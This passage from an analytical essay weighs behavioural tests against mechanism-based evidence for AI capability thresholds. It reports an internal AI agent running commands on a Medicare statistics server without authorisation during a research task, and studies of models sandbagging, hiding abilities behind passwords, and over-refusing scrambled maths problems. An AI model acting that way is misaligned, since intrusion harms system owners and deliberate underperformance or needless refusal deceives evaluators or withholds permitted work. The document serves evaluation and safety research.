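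A critic who thinks that understanding is impossible without grounding has another way out, which Rushing doesn't discuss. They could say that a model without grounding has zero chance of understanding, whether it passes or fails. That replaces the inequality in the third condition with an equality. It helps only if the critic is also certain that the model lacks grounding, because with any less confidence the term y × [P(H|E, A) − P(H|not E, A)] is still positive and x still has to be smaller than y. Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors came close to certainty in 2021, when they wrote that text from a language model "can't have been" grounded in any intent to communicate. Someone who is certain of this can consistently ignore every test, but then no test result will show them if they are wrong about grounding.

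### If a pass counts for only a little

A moderate critic could say that test results are evidence of ability, but very weak evidence. Rushing finds this view in the work of Ellie Pavlick, who wrote in 2023 that until researchers understand the internal workings of language models, the models' successes and failures reveal little about how well they serve as models of human language. Pavlick applied this equally to claims that models resemble us and claims that they don't. But her question was about the human mind, and a model quite unlike a human mind could still be very good at breaking into networks.

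To test the moderate view, Rushing writes ε for the small amount by which a pass raises the probability of the ability, so that P(H|E) − P(H) = ε. It follows that

P(H|E) − P(H|not E) = ε / P(not E).

He thinks this leaves the critic with two bad options. Suppose ε is 0.01. If half of all models fail the test, the difference between passing and failing is only 0.02. With the same four conditional probabilities of H as in the worked example, the brackets in the long equation are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Then 0.02 = 0.4 × (x − y) + 0.1, so x − y is −0.2. The feature is still 20 percentage points less common among models that pass, so the absurd result remains. The difference between passing and failing can be large only if failure is very rare. If 2% of models fail, the difference is 0.5, but then the critic has to believe that nearly everything passes, and that writing poems and solving mathematics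 problems are common in nature.

This argument is less convincing than the proof. Rushing shows that a critic can avoid the absurd result if the test is nearly uninformative either among models with the feature or among models without it. He expects few such cases. But sceptics seem to believe something close to this about language models, that the important feature is very rare and that a good score means almost nothing without it.

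Suppose a sceptic thinks that 3% of the models that pass the test have the feature, compared with 1% of those that fail. A model with the feature has a 90% chance of having the ability if it passes and a 20% chance if it fails. Without the feature, the chances are 5% and 4%. The overall chance of having the ability is then about 7.6% for a model that passes (0.03 × 0.9 + 0.97 × 0.05) and 4.2% for one that fails (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.04). On these assumptions, none of which is absurd, the feature is three times as common among models that pass, but passing is only weak evidence of the ability. Rushing has therefore refuted the claim that behaviour is no evidence at all, but a careful sceptic can still say that it is weak evidence.

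### What a leaked test does to the evidence

Instead of the rule, Rushing recommends that evaluators list the ways a model might have produced a result, estimate how likely each one is, and work out what the result would mean in each case. They should also trust a favoured theory of cognition less if a model does something the theory had ruled out.

A model might score well because of contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in its training data. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% chance that a model can attack unfamiliar software, and a model with that ability passes the test 90% of the time. If the questions are new, a model without the ability passes 10% of the time, and a pass raises the evaluator's estimate to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. If the answers have leaked into the training data, a model without the ability might pass 80% of the time, and a pass raises the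 estimate only to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.64), or 22%. An evaluator who thought a leak was as likely as not should end up at 33%.

So a high score can lose nearly all its value if the test has leaked, and Rushing's reply does not answer this part of the over-attribution objection. Leaks are also a problem for anyone who wants to exclude mechanism even as evidence. A leak is a fact about the model's history, but it matters because it suggests that the model recalled its answers. An evaluator who refused to consider how the model got its answers would have to treat a leaked test and a new one alike, and would badly misjudge one of them.

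A defender of purely behavioural evidence would tell the evaluator to write new questions. This is usually the best response, and it needs no interpretability. However, writing them takes time and expert labour, evaluators can't always be sure their new questions are new enough, and no finite set of questions covers every case. Rushing's method requires theories about how models produce their behaviour, so his paper defends behavioural tests but doesn't support the view that evaluators should look only at behaviour.

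### Outside checks and the cost of waiting

Supporters of behavioural thresholds also make a practical argument. An outside organisation can repeat a behavioural test with little more than ordinary access to the model, and two organisations that disagree can compare transcripts. Studying the mechanism requires access to the network itself, which a developer has good security reasons to withhold. A regulator that needed findings about mechanism before acting would therefore depend mostly on the developer to supply them.

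The advantage is only partial. The Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* notes that developers have the greatest visibility of both the behaviour and the capabilities of their models. A company has records of everything its agents do during training and internal use, whereas outsiders see only what happens in the tests they think to run.

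Waiting to add safeguards also risks harm. Suppose the harm would be 100 times as large as the burden of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent all of it, they are worthwhile whenever the probability of the harm without them is above 1%. In general, this break-even probability is the burden of the safeguards divided by the size of the harm. If the safeguards would prevent only half the harm, it rises to 2%.

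Evidence about mechanism matters to this decision only if it could move the estimate of p across the threshold for installing safeguards. If behavioural tests put p at 20% and a study of the network might halve it, the developer should install the safeguards whatever the study finds, because 10% would still be above the threshold.

In the leaked-test example, suppose that a model able to attack unfamiliar software has a one in five chance of causing the harm, and that a model without this ability causes none. With new questions, a pass meant a 69% chance that the model had the ability, and so a 14% chance of harm. With leaked questions, the chance of harm is about 4%. Discovering the leak cuts the evaluator's estimate of the risk by more than two thirds but doesn't change the decision.

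For the sceptic who thought that test results counted for little, the chance of harm at the same one in five is about 1.5% if the model passes and 0.8% if it fails. Evidence that the sceptic considers almost worthless is still enough to decide whether the safeguards are worthwhile, so someone who thinks tests are weak evidence can't conclude that a developer may ignore them.

Near the line, a study of mechanism can be worth paying for. Suppose the tests put p at 2%. A study has a 60% chance of finding signs of copying, which would lower the estimate to 0.5%, and a 40% chance of finding none, which would raise it to 4.25%. Without the study, the developer installs the safeguards and pays 1. With it, the developer has a 60% chance of skipping the safeguards and accepting an expected harm of 0.5, and a 40% chance of paying 1 for them, for an average of 0.7. The study is therefore worth up to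 0.3, as long as it doesn't delay anything.

Waiting for the study can easily cancel that gain. If these figures cover one year and the study takes six months, leaving the model unprotected in the meantime would save 0.5 in safeguard costs but add 1 in expected harm. The developer would do better to install the safeguards at once and remove them if the study is reassuring. Companies may be slow to do this voluntarily, since they pay for the safeguards while other people suffer most of the harm.

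All these figures are invented, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. If safeguards kept a useful model away from doctors and researchers, the harm they do might be 10 rather than 1, and the threshold would be 10%. The critics who worry about false alarms could accept the calculation and dispute only the numbers. Tests also cannot measure a probability precisely enough to separate 0.8% from 1.5%. And developers may never be able to show that a capable model falls below a threshold as low as 1%. Every capable model would then need the safeguards, and the threshold would no longer distinguish between them.

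### The Medicare breach

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to Medicare's statistics portal.

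OpenAI later explained to Services Australia that the model had found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted any data, or kept a way back in. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, describes the portal's contents as non-sensitive, while Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, write that it contained private information. Both articles report that the agent didn't access anyone's medical records.

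People could see that something had gone wrong without knowing how the agent reasoned. The agent may have worked out the flaw from the way the portal responded, or it may have recognised a kind of flaw described many times in its training data. Either way, the server ran its instructions and Services Australia had to fix the same flaw. A single success was also enough to harm the agency. An evaluator would need many more attempts, and would have to count the one that failed that morning, to conclude that the agent could reliably break into government websites.

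The responses were also based on what the models did. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) because its models had accessed government websites in unauthorised ways during internal training and evaluation. The government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator in November, with powers to impose significant penalties on companies that don't allow independent checks of their models or don't quickly report cybersecurity incidents. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that officials also recommended considering a new criminal offence of failure to prevent. It would apply when a company develops a model that "engages in harmful conduct" and doesn't take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

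That wording makes the model's conduct the trigger, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that the model reasoned its way to the harm or intended it. Mechanism could still come up when a court considered what steps were reasonable, for instance if the company's researchers had seen a warning sign inside the network and ignored it. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said no company should be able to argue that it "didn't know the computer was loaded".

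The breach was far too small to be the kind of catastrophe that thresholds address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called its direct implications minor, although he also called the incident completely unacceptable. PM&C judged that it mattered less for the immediate damage than for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness. The breach is better evidence that harm comes from behaviour than that tests reveal enough about behaviour in advance, because it happened during OpenAI's own training and evaluation, while the agent was working on a health spending task that nobody had set as a hacking test.

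The behaviour also took a long time to observe. Information Age reports that OpenAI's security team looked back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had documented the breach by August 12, nearly eight weeks after it happened. The company waited another 29 days to tell Services Australia, and then wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily inbox check. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, a security company, told Coker that if a laboratory with OpenAI's resources couldn't see its own agent probing someone else's system in real time, other organisations should assume they can't either unless they monitor their agents as they run.

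## The elicitation gap

The agent that broke into the Medicare portal used an ability that nobody was testing at the time. Even when evaluators do test for an ability, they can record much less of it than the model has. The elicitation gap is the best performance anyone could get from a model minus the performance measured in a test. If a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and a more determined evaluator could have got it to solve 65%, the gap is 25 percentage points. Since a test gives only a lower bound on the best performance, the true gap may be larger than any estimate.

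A model's best performance also depends on who is trying to elicit it and how much they can spend. For misuse, Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests comparing the evaluators with the attackers they stand in for. A hundred full-time contractors are probably better at getting dangerous work out of a model than any lone terrorist. But someone else may later publish a better technique than the contractors used, so the developer has to keep repeating the tests.

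A test can understate what a model can do because the prompt is poor, or because the model lacks a tool that an attacker would give it, such as a web browser. Evaluators may stop the model before it finishes. The model may also refuse the task or deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. Evaluators can reduce refusals by testing "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack its safeguards, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes. But Redwood Research warns that even a helpful-only model may avoid harmful tasks, or may imitate how a person would attempt a task when another method would work better.

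### Improvements after training

Some of the gap comes from techniques invented after the test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) collects published results on techniques that improve a finished model, and compares them by how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. For example, if a model scores 50% with a search engine, and a model without one would need five times as much training compute to match that score, the search engine has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

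Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5, and some of more than 20. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3's training had taken about 20 times as much compute. Training it to use the tools took about 0.1% as much compute as its original training. Asking a model to work step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks and needed no extra training, though each answer took about ten times as much compute.

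These gains are large compared with the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy, which a single technique could have used up in the fields where it worked. Davidson and colleagues also recommended a safety buffer, so that protective measures start below the level of capability that seems dangerous. They ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many models now write out their steps without being asked, so part of what counted as elicitation in 2023 has become ordinary behaviour.

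### How much computing a test allows

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has made larger and more recent measurements. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI more tokens than evaluators usually allow. Each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right.

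| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

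The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains in software engineering were small partly because the limits were already generous, but in medicine the models gained almost nothing from 600 times as many tokens.

For most of these benchmarks, a task counted as solved if any of the submitted answers was right. This scoring is too generous if the model's user can't recognise a right answer. It suits hacking better, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting more than once added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 without it.

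McFadyen and colleagues also looked at ten models' results on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and every model was still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of such tasks only after using 10 million tokens or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the figure was 14 hours. The same models would therefore fall below a threshold set at eight-hour tasks if tested with the smaller limit, and above it if tested with the larger one.

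AISI says it used the lower limit partly because models otherwise succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate a time. In a simulated attack on a company network, AISI found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that this required no particular technical skill from the person running the model.

Newer models gain more from a high limit than older ones do, so a test with a fixed limit will tend to miss more of their capability as models improve. A score therefore means little without the conditions that produced it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, describes a capability claim that omits those conditions as a claim about "a testing configuration".

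### What a 1% success rate can mean

The number of attempts matters as well as their length. Suppose a model tries a large set of hacking tasks once each and succeeds 1% of the time. If it has a 1% chance on every task and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in 300 attempts at the same task is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

But the 1% average could also mean that the model always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the rest. In that case, 300 attempts at a randomly chosen task still give only a 1% chance of solving it.

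| | 1% chance on every task | 1% of tasks always solved, the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on one attempt | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of success within 300 attempts at one random task | 95% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one success on 300 random tasks, one attempt each | 95% | 95% |
| Of 1,000 tasks tried ten times each, number solved at least once | About 96 | 10 |
| Of the same 1,000 tasks, number solved all ten times | 0 | 10 |

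The owner of a particular network has far more to fear from a model with a small chance against every target than from one that can always break into some targets but not others. An attacker who doesn't care whom they hit would do equally well with either model, because 300 different targets probably include at least one that the second model can always break into. One attempt per task can't distinguish the two models, but ten attempts can, as the last two rows show.

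Real models fall somewhere in between. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that the failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially as the number of attempts grows. The average over many problems improves more slowly, following a power law, because the model has only a tiny chance of solving some of them on each attempt. Attempts may also not be independent, since a target's owner might notice the first attack and block the next 299.

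McFadyen and colleagues separately measured how many tasks a model can solve (reach) and how consistently it solves them (reliability). They counted a task as within reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts, to exclude lucky successes. A model with a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt would meet that standard on only about one task in 1,000. The rule is sensible for comparing models, but it excludes the lucky successes that an attacker planning 300 attempts is counting on.

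### Abilities hidden behind a password

To find out how well elicitation works, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability through further training without the password.

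A single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as coding and mathematics. Recovering it on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Unlocking one subject tended to unlock others, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords.

Poor demonstrations didn't recover all of the locked model's ability, however many the researchers used. This weakens evaluations like Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Without good demonstrations, the researchers could still recover most of the coding ability by using reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. This worked less well for mathematics, because the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward. The same problem could arise with a model that is better at a dangerous task than any person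 who might demonstrate it.

Hidden abilities may be harder to recover in ordinary models than in deliberately locked ones. When Greenblatt and colleagues built the lock into small models from the start of training, unlocking them took two to four times as much data. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adds that if a model is trivial to unlock, success shows only that the lock was weak, and the method may fail on more capable models.

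### Trying to catch a sandbagger

Hofstätter and colleagues also worked on recovering abilities from password-locked models in 2025. Later that year, AISI tested whether evaluators could tell which models were hiding abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that the team had trained to imitate an 8-billion-parameter model unless given a password. The other three were not trained to underperform, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

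The other team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It judged only one model correctly. It suspected all three honest models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". One of the honest models, Yew, was the small 8-billion-parameter model padded with layers that did nothing. The evaluators expected more from a model of its apparent size, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate.

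The internal evidence was better than the transcripts but hard to trust. The evaluators used probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise dishonesty from a network's activity. These correctly pointed to Cedar on many tasks, but they also reacted to double negatives and didn't work on Oak, so the team didn't rely on them much.

In a second round, the evaluators could also train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration greatly improved Cedar's scores, and the evaluators identified Cedar as a sandbagger. They still judged only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time to train Oak on hacking, the one task where Oak was hiding its ability. Later analysis found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points. But demonstrations sometimes improved the honest models' scores too, in one case by 10 points on difficult science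 questions.

Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, developers use training to remove possible sandbagging rather than try to detect it. To find out what a model can do, an evaluator doesn't need to know why it was underperforming. We can't infer from the experiment how often real models sandbag, because the researchers trained Cedar and Oak to do it. A model that sandbagged without being trained to might be easier or harder to catch.

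The training also has to cover the right task. Training on demonstrations of other tasks often improved Cedar, which underperformed on nearly everything, but this approach is unreliable against a model that holds back selectively. Redwood Research describes a developer who divides ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. A model that sandbags only when asked to collude with other models could still go undetected if collusion is among the five test tasks. But training the model directly on collusion may teach it to collude.

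### Revealing an ability or creating one

So it matters whether training has revealed an ability or created one. Taylor and colleagues found that it clearly created one in tic-tac-toe, where training on one demonstration raised most models' scores to nearly 100%. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves it had seen. The result for Oak is less clear. The password improved its hacking score by 13 points, but the demonstration improved it by about 35. The training might have taught Oak something new, or it might have brought out ability that the password didn't.

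Greenblatt and colleagues suggest an informal rule for prompts: a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt isn't reasonable if it effectively supplies the ability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional would, but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. This definition deliberately leaves out abilities that need further training, although someone who stole the weights could do that training.

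Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose classifying training by what the model could practically produce beforehand, given a limited number of attempts. Training elicits an ability if it only makes those answers more common, and creates one if it lets the model produce answers it practically could not before.

They use a standard formula for reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point. If the model originally gives answer y with probability p₀(y), and the answer earns reward R(y), the ideal result of training is a new probability proportional to

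p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β),

where a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. Suppose right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0 and β is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^5, or about 148. A model that was right 1% of the time becomes right 60% of the time, which looks like a new ability but isn't one in Li and Liu's sense. A model that was right one time in a million is still right only about one time in 6,700, and a model that had no chance of being right still has none.

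Some abilities need a long series of unlikely steps that a model would almost never complete by chance. Li and Liu think training can create these abilities if it adds something such as search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps.

The distinction between revealing an ability and creating one requires a limit on the number of attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) instead counts a problem as within a model's boundary if the model would solve it at least once in unlimited attempts. Language models give nearly every text some tiny probability, so almost no ability would count as new by that standard. Even UNIFORM, Harding and Sharadin's program that picks words at random, could eventually write any proof. With a limit, though, the same training could count as revealing an ability for someone who can make 10,000 attempts and as creating it for someone who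 can make only ten. Li and Liu accept that their line depends on the limit chosen.

Experiments with repeated attempts have given mixed results. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a model's success on a single attempt by 2.1 percentage points, but the share of problems it could solve within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The training made the model more reliable but did not enable it to solve more problems overall. By contrast, an agent described in *KARL* (2026) did better with two attempts after training than it had with sixteen before. But a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all sixteen times in about 85% of cases, so some of the solutions that seemed new may only have been rare before training.

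*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) has stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can create a capability. Its model solved none of a family of puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that about two thirds of the mathematics and coding studies it reviewed emphasised better results on single attempts, and about one third reported that models solved a wider range of problems. According to this review, it is still an open question whether reinforcement learning creates new capabilities.

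### How much information the training adds

Another approach is to measure how much a model has to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before training. They propose adding up how much worse the model does on each new training example than it will do once training is finished:

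EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L).

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. If the model assigns probability p to the right answer, its loss in bits is −log₂ p.

Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions, for a loss of 2 bits, and finish training with a loss of 0.2 bits. One improves abruptly after ten examples, so its EDL is 10 × 1.8 = 18 bits. The other improves steadily over 1,000 examples, so its EDL is about 1,000 × 0.9 = 900 bits. Both have the same scores before and after training, but the first needed very little information, probably because it already knew the subject and only had to learn what kind of answer the evaluator wanted.

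*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* similarly found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters produced up to half of the improvement from training the whole model. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them hold 1,600 bits, about as much as two sentences of plain text. Most of the knowledge behind the improvement must already have been in the model.

Training on a small amount of information is evidence that it revealed an existing ability only if the information was too little to contain that ability. Two sentences, for example, are more than enough to record a winning game of tic-tac-toe. But one demonstration can't contain the solutions to thousands of different coding problems, so when it restores a model's performance on all of them, it has almost certainly revealed an existing ability. Many cases will be mixed. A model might know everything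 about a procedure except one step, and a single sentence could then complete the ability without supplying most of it.

### Whether the line depends on mechanism

An evaluator can apply all of these tests without understanding the network's computation. The evaluator needs the weights to train the model, but the evidence is success rates, the probabilities the model gives to answers, and whether the improvement carries over to other tasks. Revealing a capability and creating one differ by degree, and the evaluator can usually tell from behaviour roughly where a case lies.

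Looking inside the network is most useful before training, or when nobody can provide good demonstrations. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares a locked model's activity when it answers normally and when researchers have written the beginning of its answer. The comparison suggests which attention heads, components that pass information between words, might be involved in hiding the ability. The researchers can then intervene on those heads, but they still need a better score to show that the intervention worked.

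Cedar behaved like a weak model on most tests, but it showed its hidden ability when given its password or after one demonstration, which is how the researchers knew the ability was there. Someone who wants thresholds to depend on mechanism could cite Cedar as proof, because the difference was inside the model. But a hidden ability also appears in the model's behaviour, only under conditions other than those the evaluators observed. The gap is therefore a good reason to be suspicious of low scores and to include conditions that can reveal hidden abilities when defining a threshold by behaviour, but not a reason to define the threshold by mechanism.

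The cost of the extra training and the knowledge an attacker would need matter more for a threshold than whether the training reveals an old skill or teaches a new one. If a thief could make a stolen model dangerous with one published demonstration, the developer needs to guard the weights in either case. If the training requires a working protocol for a particular pathogen, only someone who already has the protocol could do it.

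## Brittleness under distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and those it handles in use. A model is brittle if its performance falls sharply after a change that leaves the task essentially the same. Test scores can understate a model's ability, or overstate it if the test resembles the training data more than real-world cases do.

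The invented models Deriver and Reciter both solved 60% of the original hacking tasks, but Deriver solved 55% of the unfamiliar ones and Reciter 5%. If half of all real targets resemble the original tasks, Reciter should succeed against 32.5% of them (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 5) and Deriver against 57.5%. If only a tenth do, Reciter should succeed against 10.5% and Deriver against 55.5%. An evaluator who knows which shortcut a model uses should know where to look for failures, because the shortcut fails when its cue no longer goes together with the right answer.

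### A shortcut that predicted its own failures

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested this idea on language models of the time. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but a model could get this right by answering yes whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. That shortcut gives the wrong answer if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge".

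In the standard training set, 2,158 examples supported this shortcut and only 261 contradicted it. McCoy and colleagues wrote 30,000 new sentence pairs to test the shortcut and two narrower versions, one based on an unbroken run of words and the other on a complete grammatical unit. The shortcuts gave the right answer for half of the pairs.

All four models tested, including the then state-of-the-art BERT, had scored well on the ordinary test. They were almost always right on the new pairs where the shortcuts worked. Where the shortcuts failed, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. A model that just found these sentences hard would have scored closer to 50%, so the low scores are good evidence that the models were following something like the shortcuts.

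BERT got every example wrong when the subject and object changed places, even though other research had found that it could tell subjects from objects. Adding similar examples to the training data reduced the problem, which suggests that much of the fault lay in the data. These models are now outdated, but McCoy and colleagues' method is still useful. They formed a hypothesis about mechanism from the training data and tested it through behaviour, without examining the networks' internals.

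### Beating a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo's losses to these adversaries are the best-known failure of a superhuman system, and nobody predicted them. The adversaries could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its weights.

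The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead, and its training took 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that blocked these early passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Training a second adversary revealed a different weakness in KataGo. This adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo set to play much better than the best humans, and still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched so deeply that a move could take over an hour on a home computer. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Yet human amateurs can beat this adversary, because it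 isn't good at Go in general.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. KataGo's developer then added ring positions to a small share of its training games. This stopped the original adversary, but with further training the adversary won 47% of games against the patched program. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new ring attacks beat two later versions in 65% and 56% of games.

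Wang and colleagues also looked inside the network, comparing a ring position with one that differed by a single stone. A few channels of one layer differed strongly between the two. This was a useful clue, but they knew where to look only after the attack. KataGo had been public since 2019 and, as far as they knew, nobody had exploited either weakness.

KataGo remained superhuman against anyone who didn't know how to exploit its ring weakness. A similar weakness in a hacking model would do little to protect its victims unless they found it first. This kind of brittleness is more worrying in an AI system that guards something, because attackers can keep searching for the cases it gets wrong.

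### Altered school mathematics

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) did similar experiments with reasoning in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made harder versions with one or two extra clauses, and versions with a clause irrelevant to the answer. They tested 25 models, and the table shows the percentage of questions that four of them answered correctly.

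| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In one question with an irrelevant clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning formally.

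The evidence from new names and numbers is weaker than it first seemed. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open models with a method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, and after controlling for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their result isn't significant under a different test that other researchers prefer.

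The eight models also seemed to fail for different reasons. When Długosz and colleagues had phi-2 write a short program and let a computer do the sums, its drop disappeared, so arithmetic was probably the cause. The drop in gemma-2b disappeared when the worked examples in the prompt listed each quantity separately, which suggests that it had been losing track of which number belonged to what. For just two models, the only explanation they could find was patterns learned in training.

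The reanalysis didn't cover OpenAI's models or the irrelevant clauses, which had caused the biggest drops in accuracy. Those drops are harder to dismiss, though a habit of guessing what the teacher wants could explain part of them. School problems rarely mention a number for no reason, so a pupil might also subtract the small kiwis.

Newer models cope much better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, a 2026 test on the same 100 problems, found that accuracy collapsed only for GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, when the problems contained distractions. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled questions from a difficult American mathematics competition in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words or mixing in a second problem. In all but the simplest case, they told the model how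 to undo the scrambling. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 53% for Nemotron-7B, a small open model.

Claude Opus 4.6's score fell 52%, mostly because the model refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attack. An evaluator who saw only the score might have mistaken these refusals for brittleness.

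Some weaknesses remain even in strong models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text of the 2024 questions ran back and forth across a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that frontier models still lose accuracy on altered olympiad problems. In some of these problems, experts exploit mathematical conventions and unstated assumptions, much as the Go adversaries exploited KataGo's blind spots. Good scores on GSM-Symbolic, a well-known robustness test, may reflect memorisation. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) points out that the test was public before the training cutoff of Claude Haiku 4.5, the model the paper tested.

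### Puzzles with many steps

A model may also break down when a task becomes longer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the Apple paper that Bubeck dismissed, found this using four puzzles that the researchers could make larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

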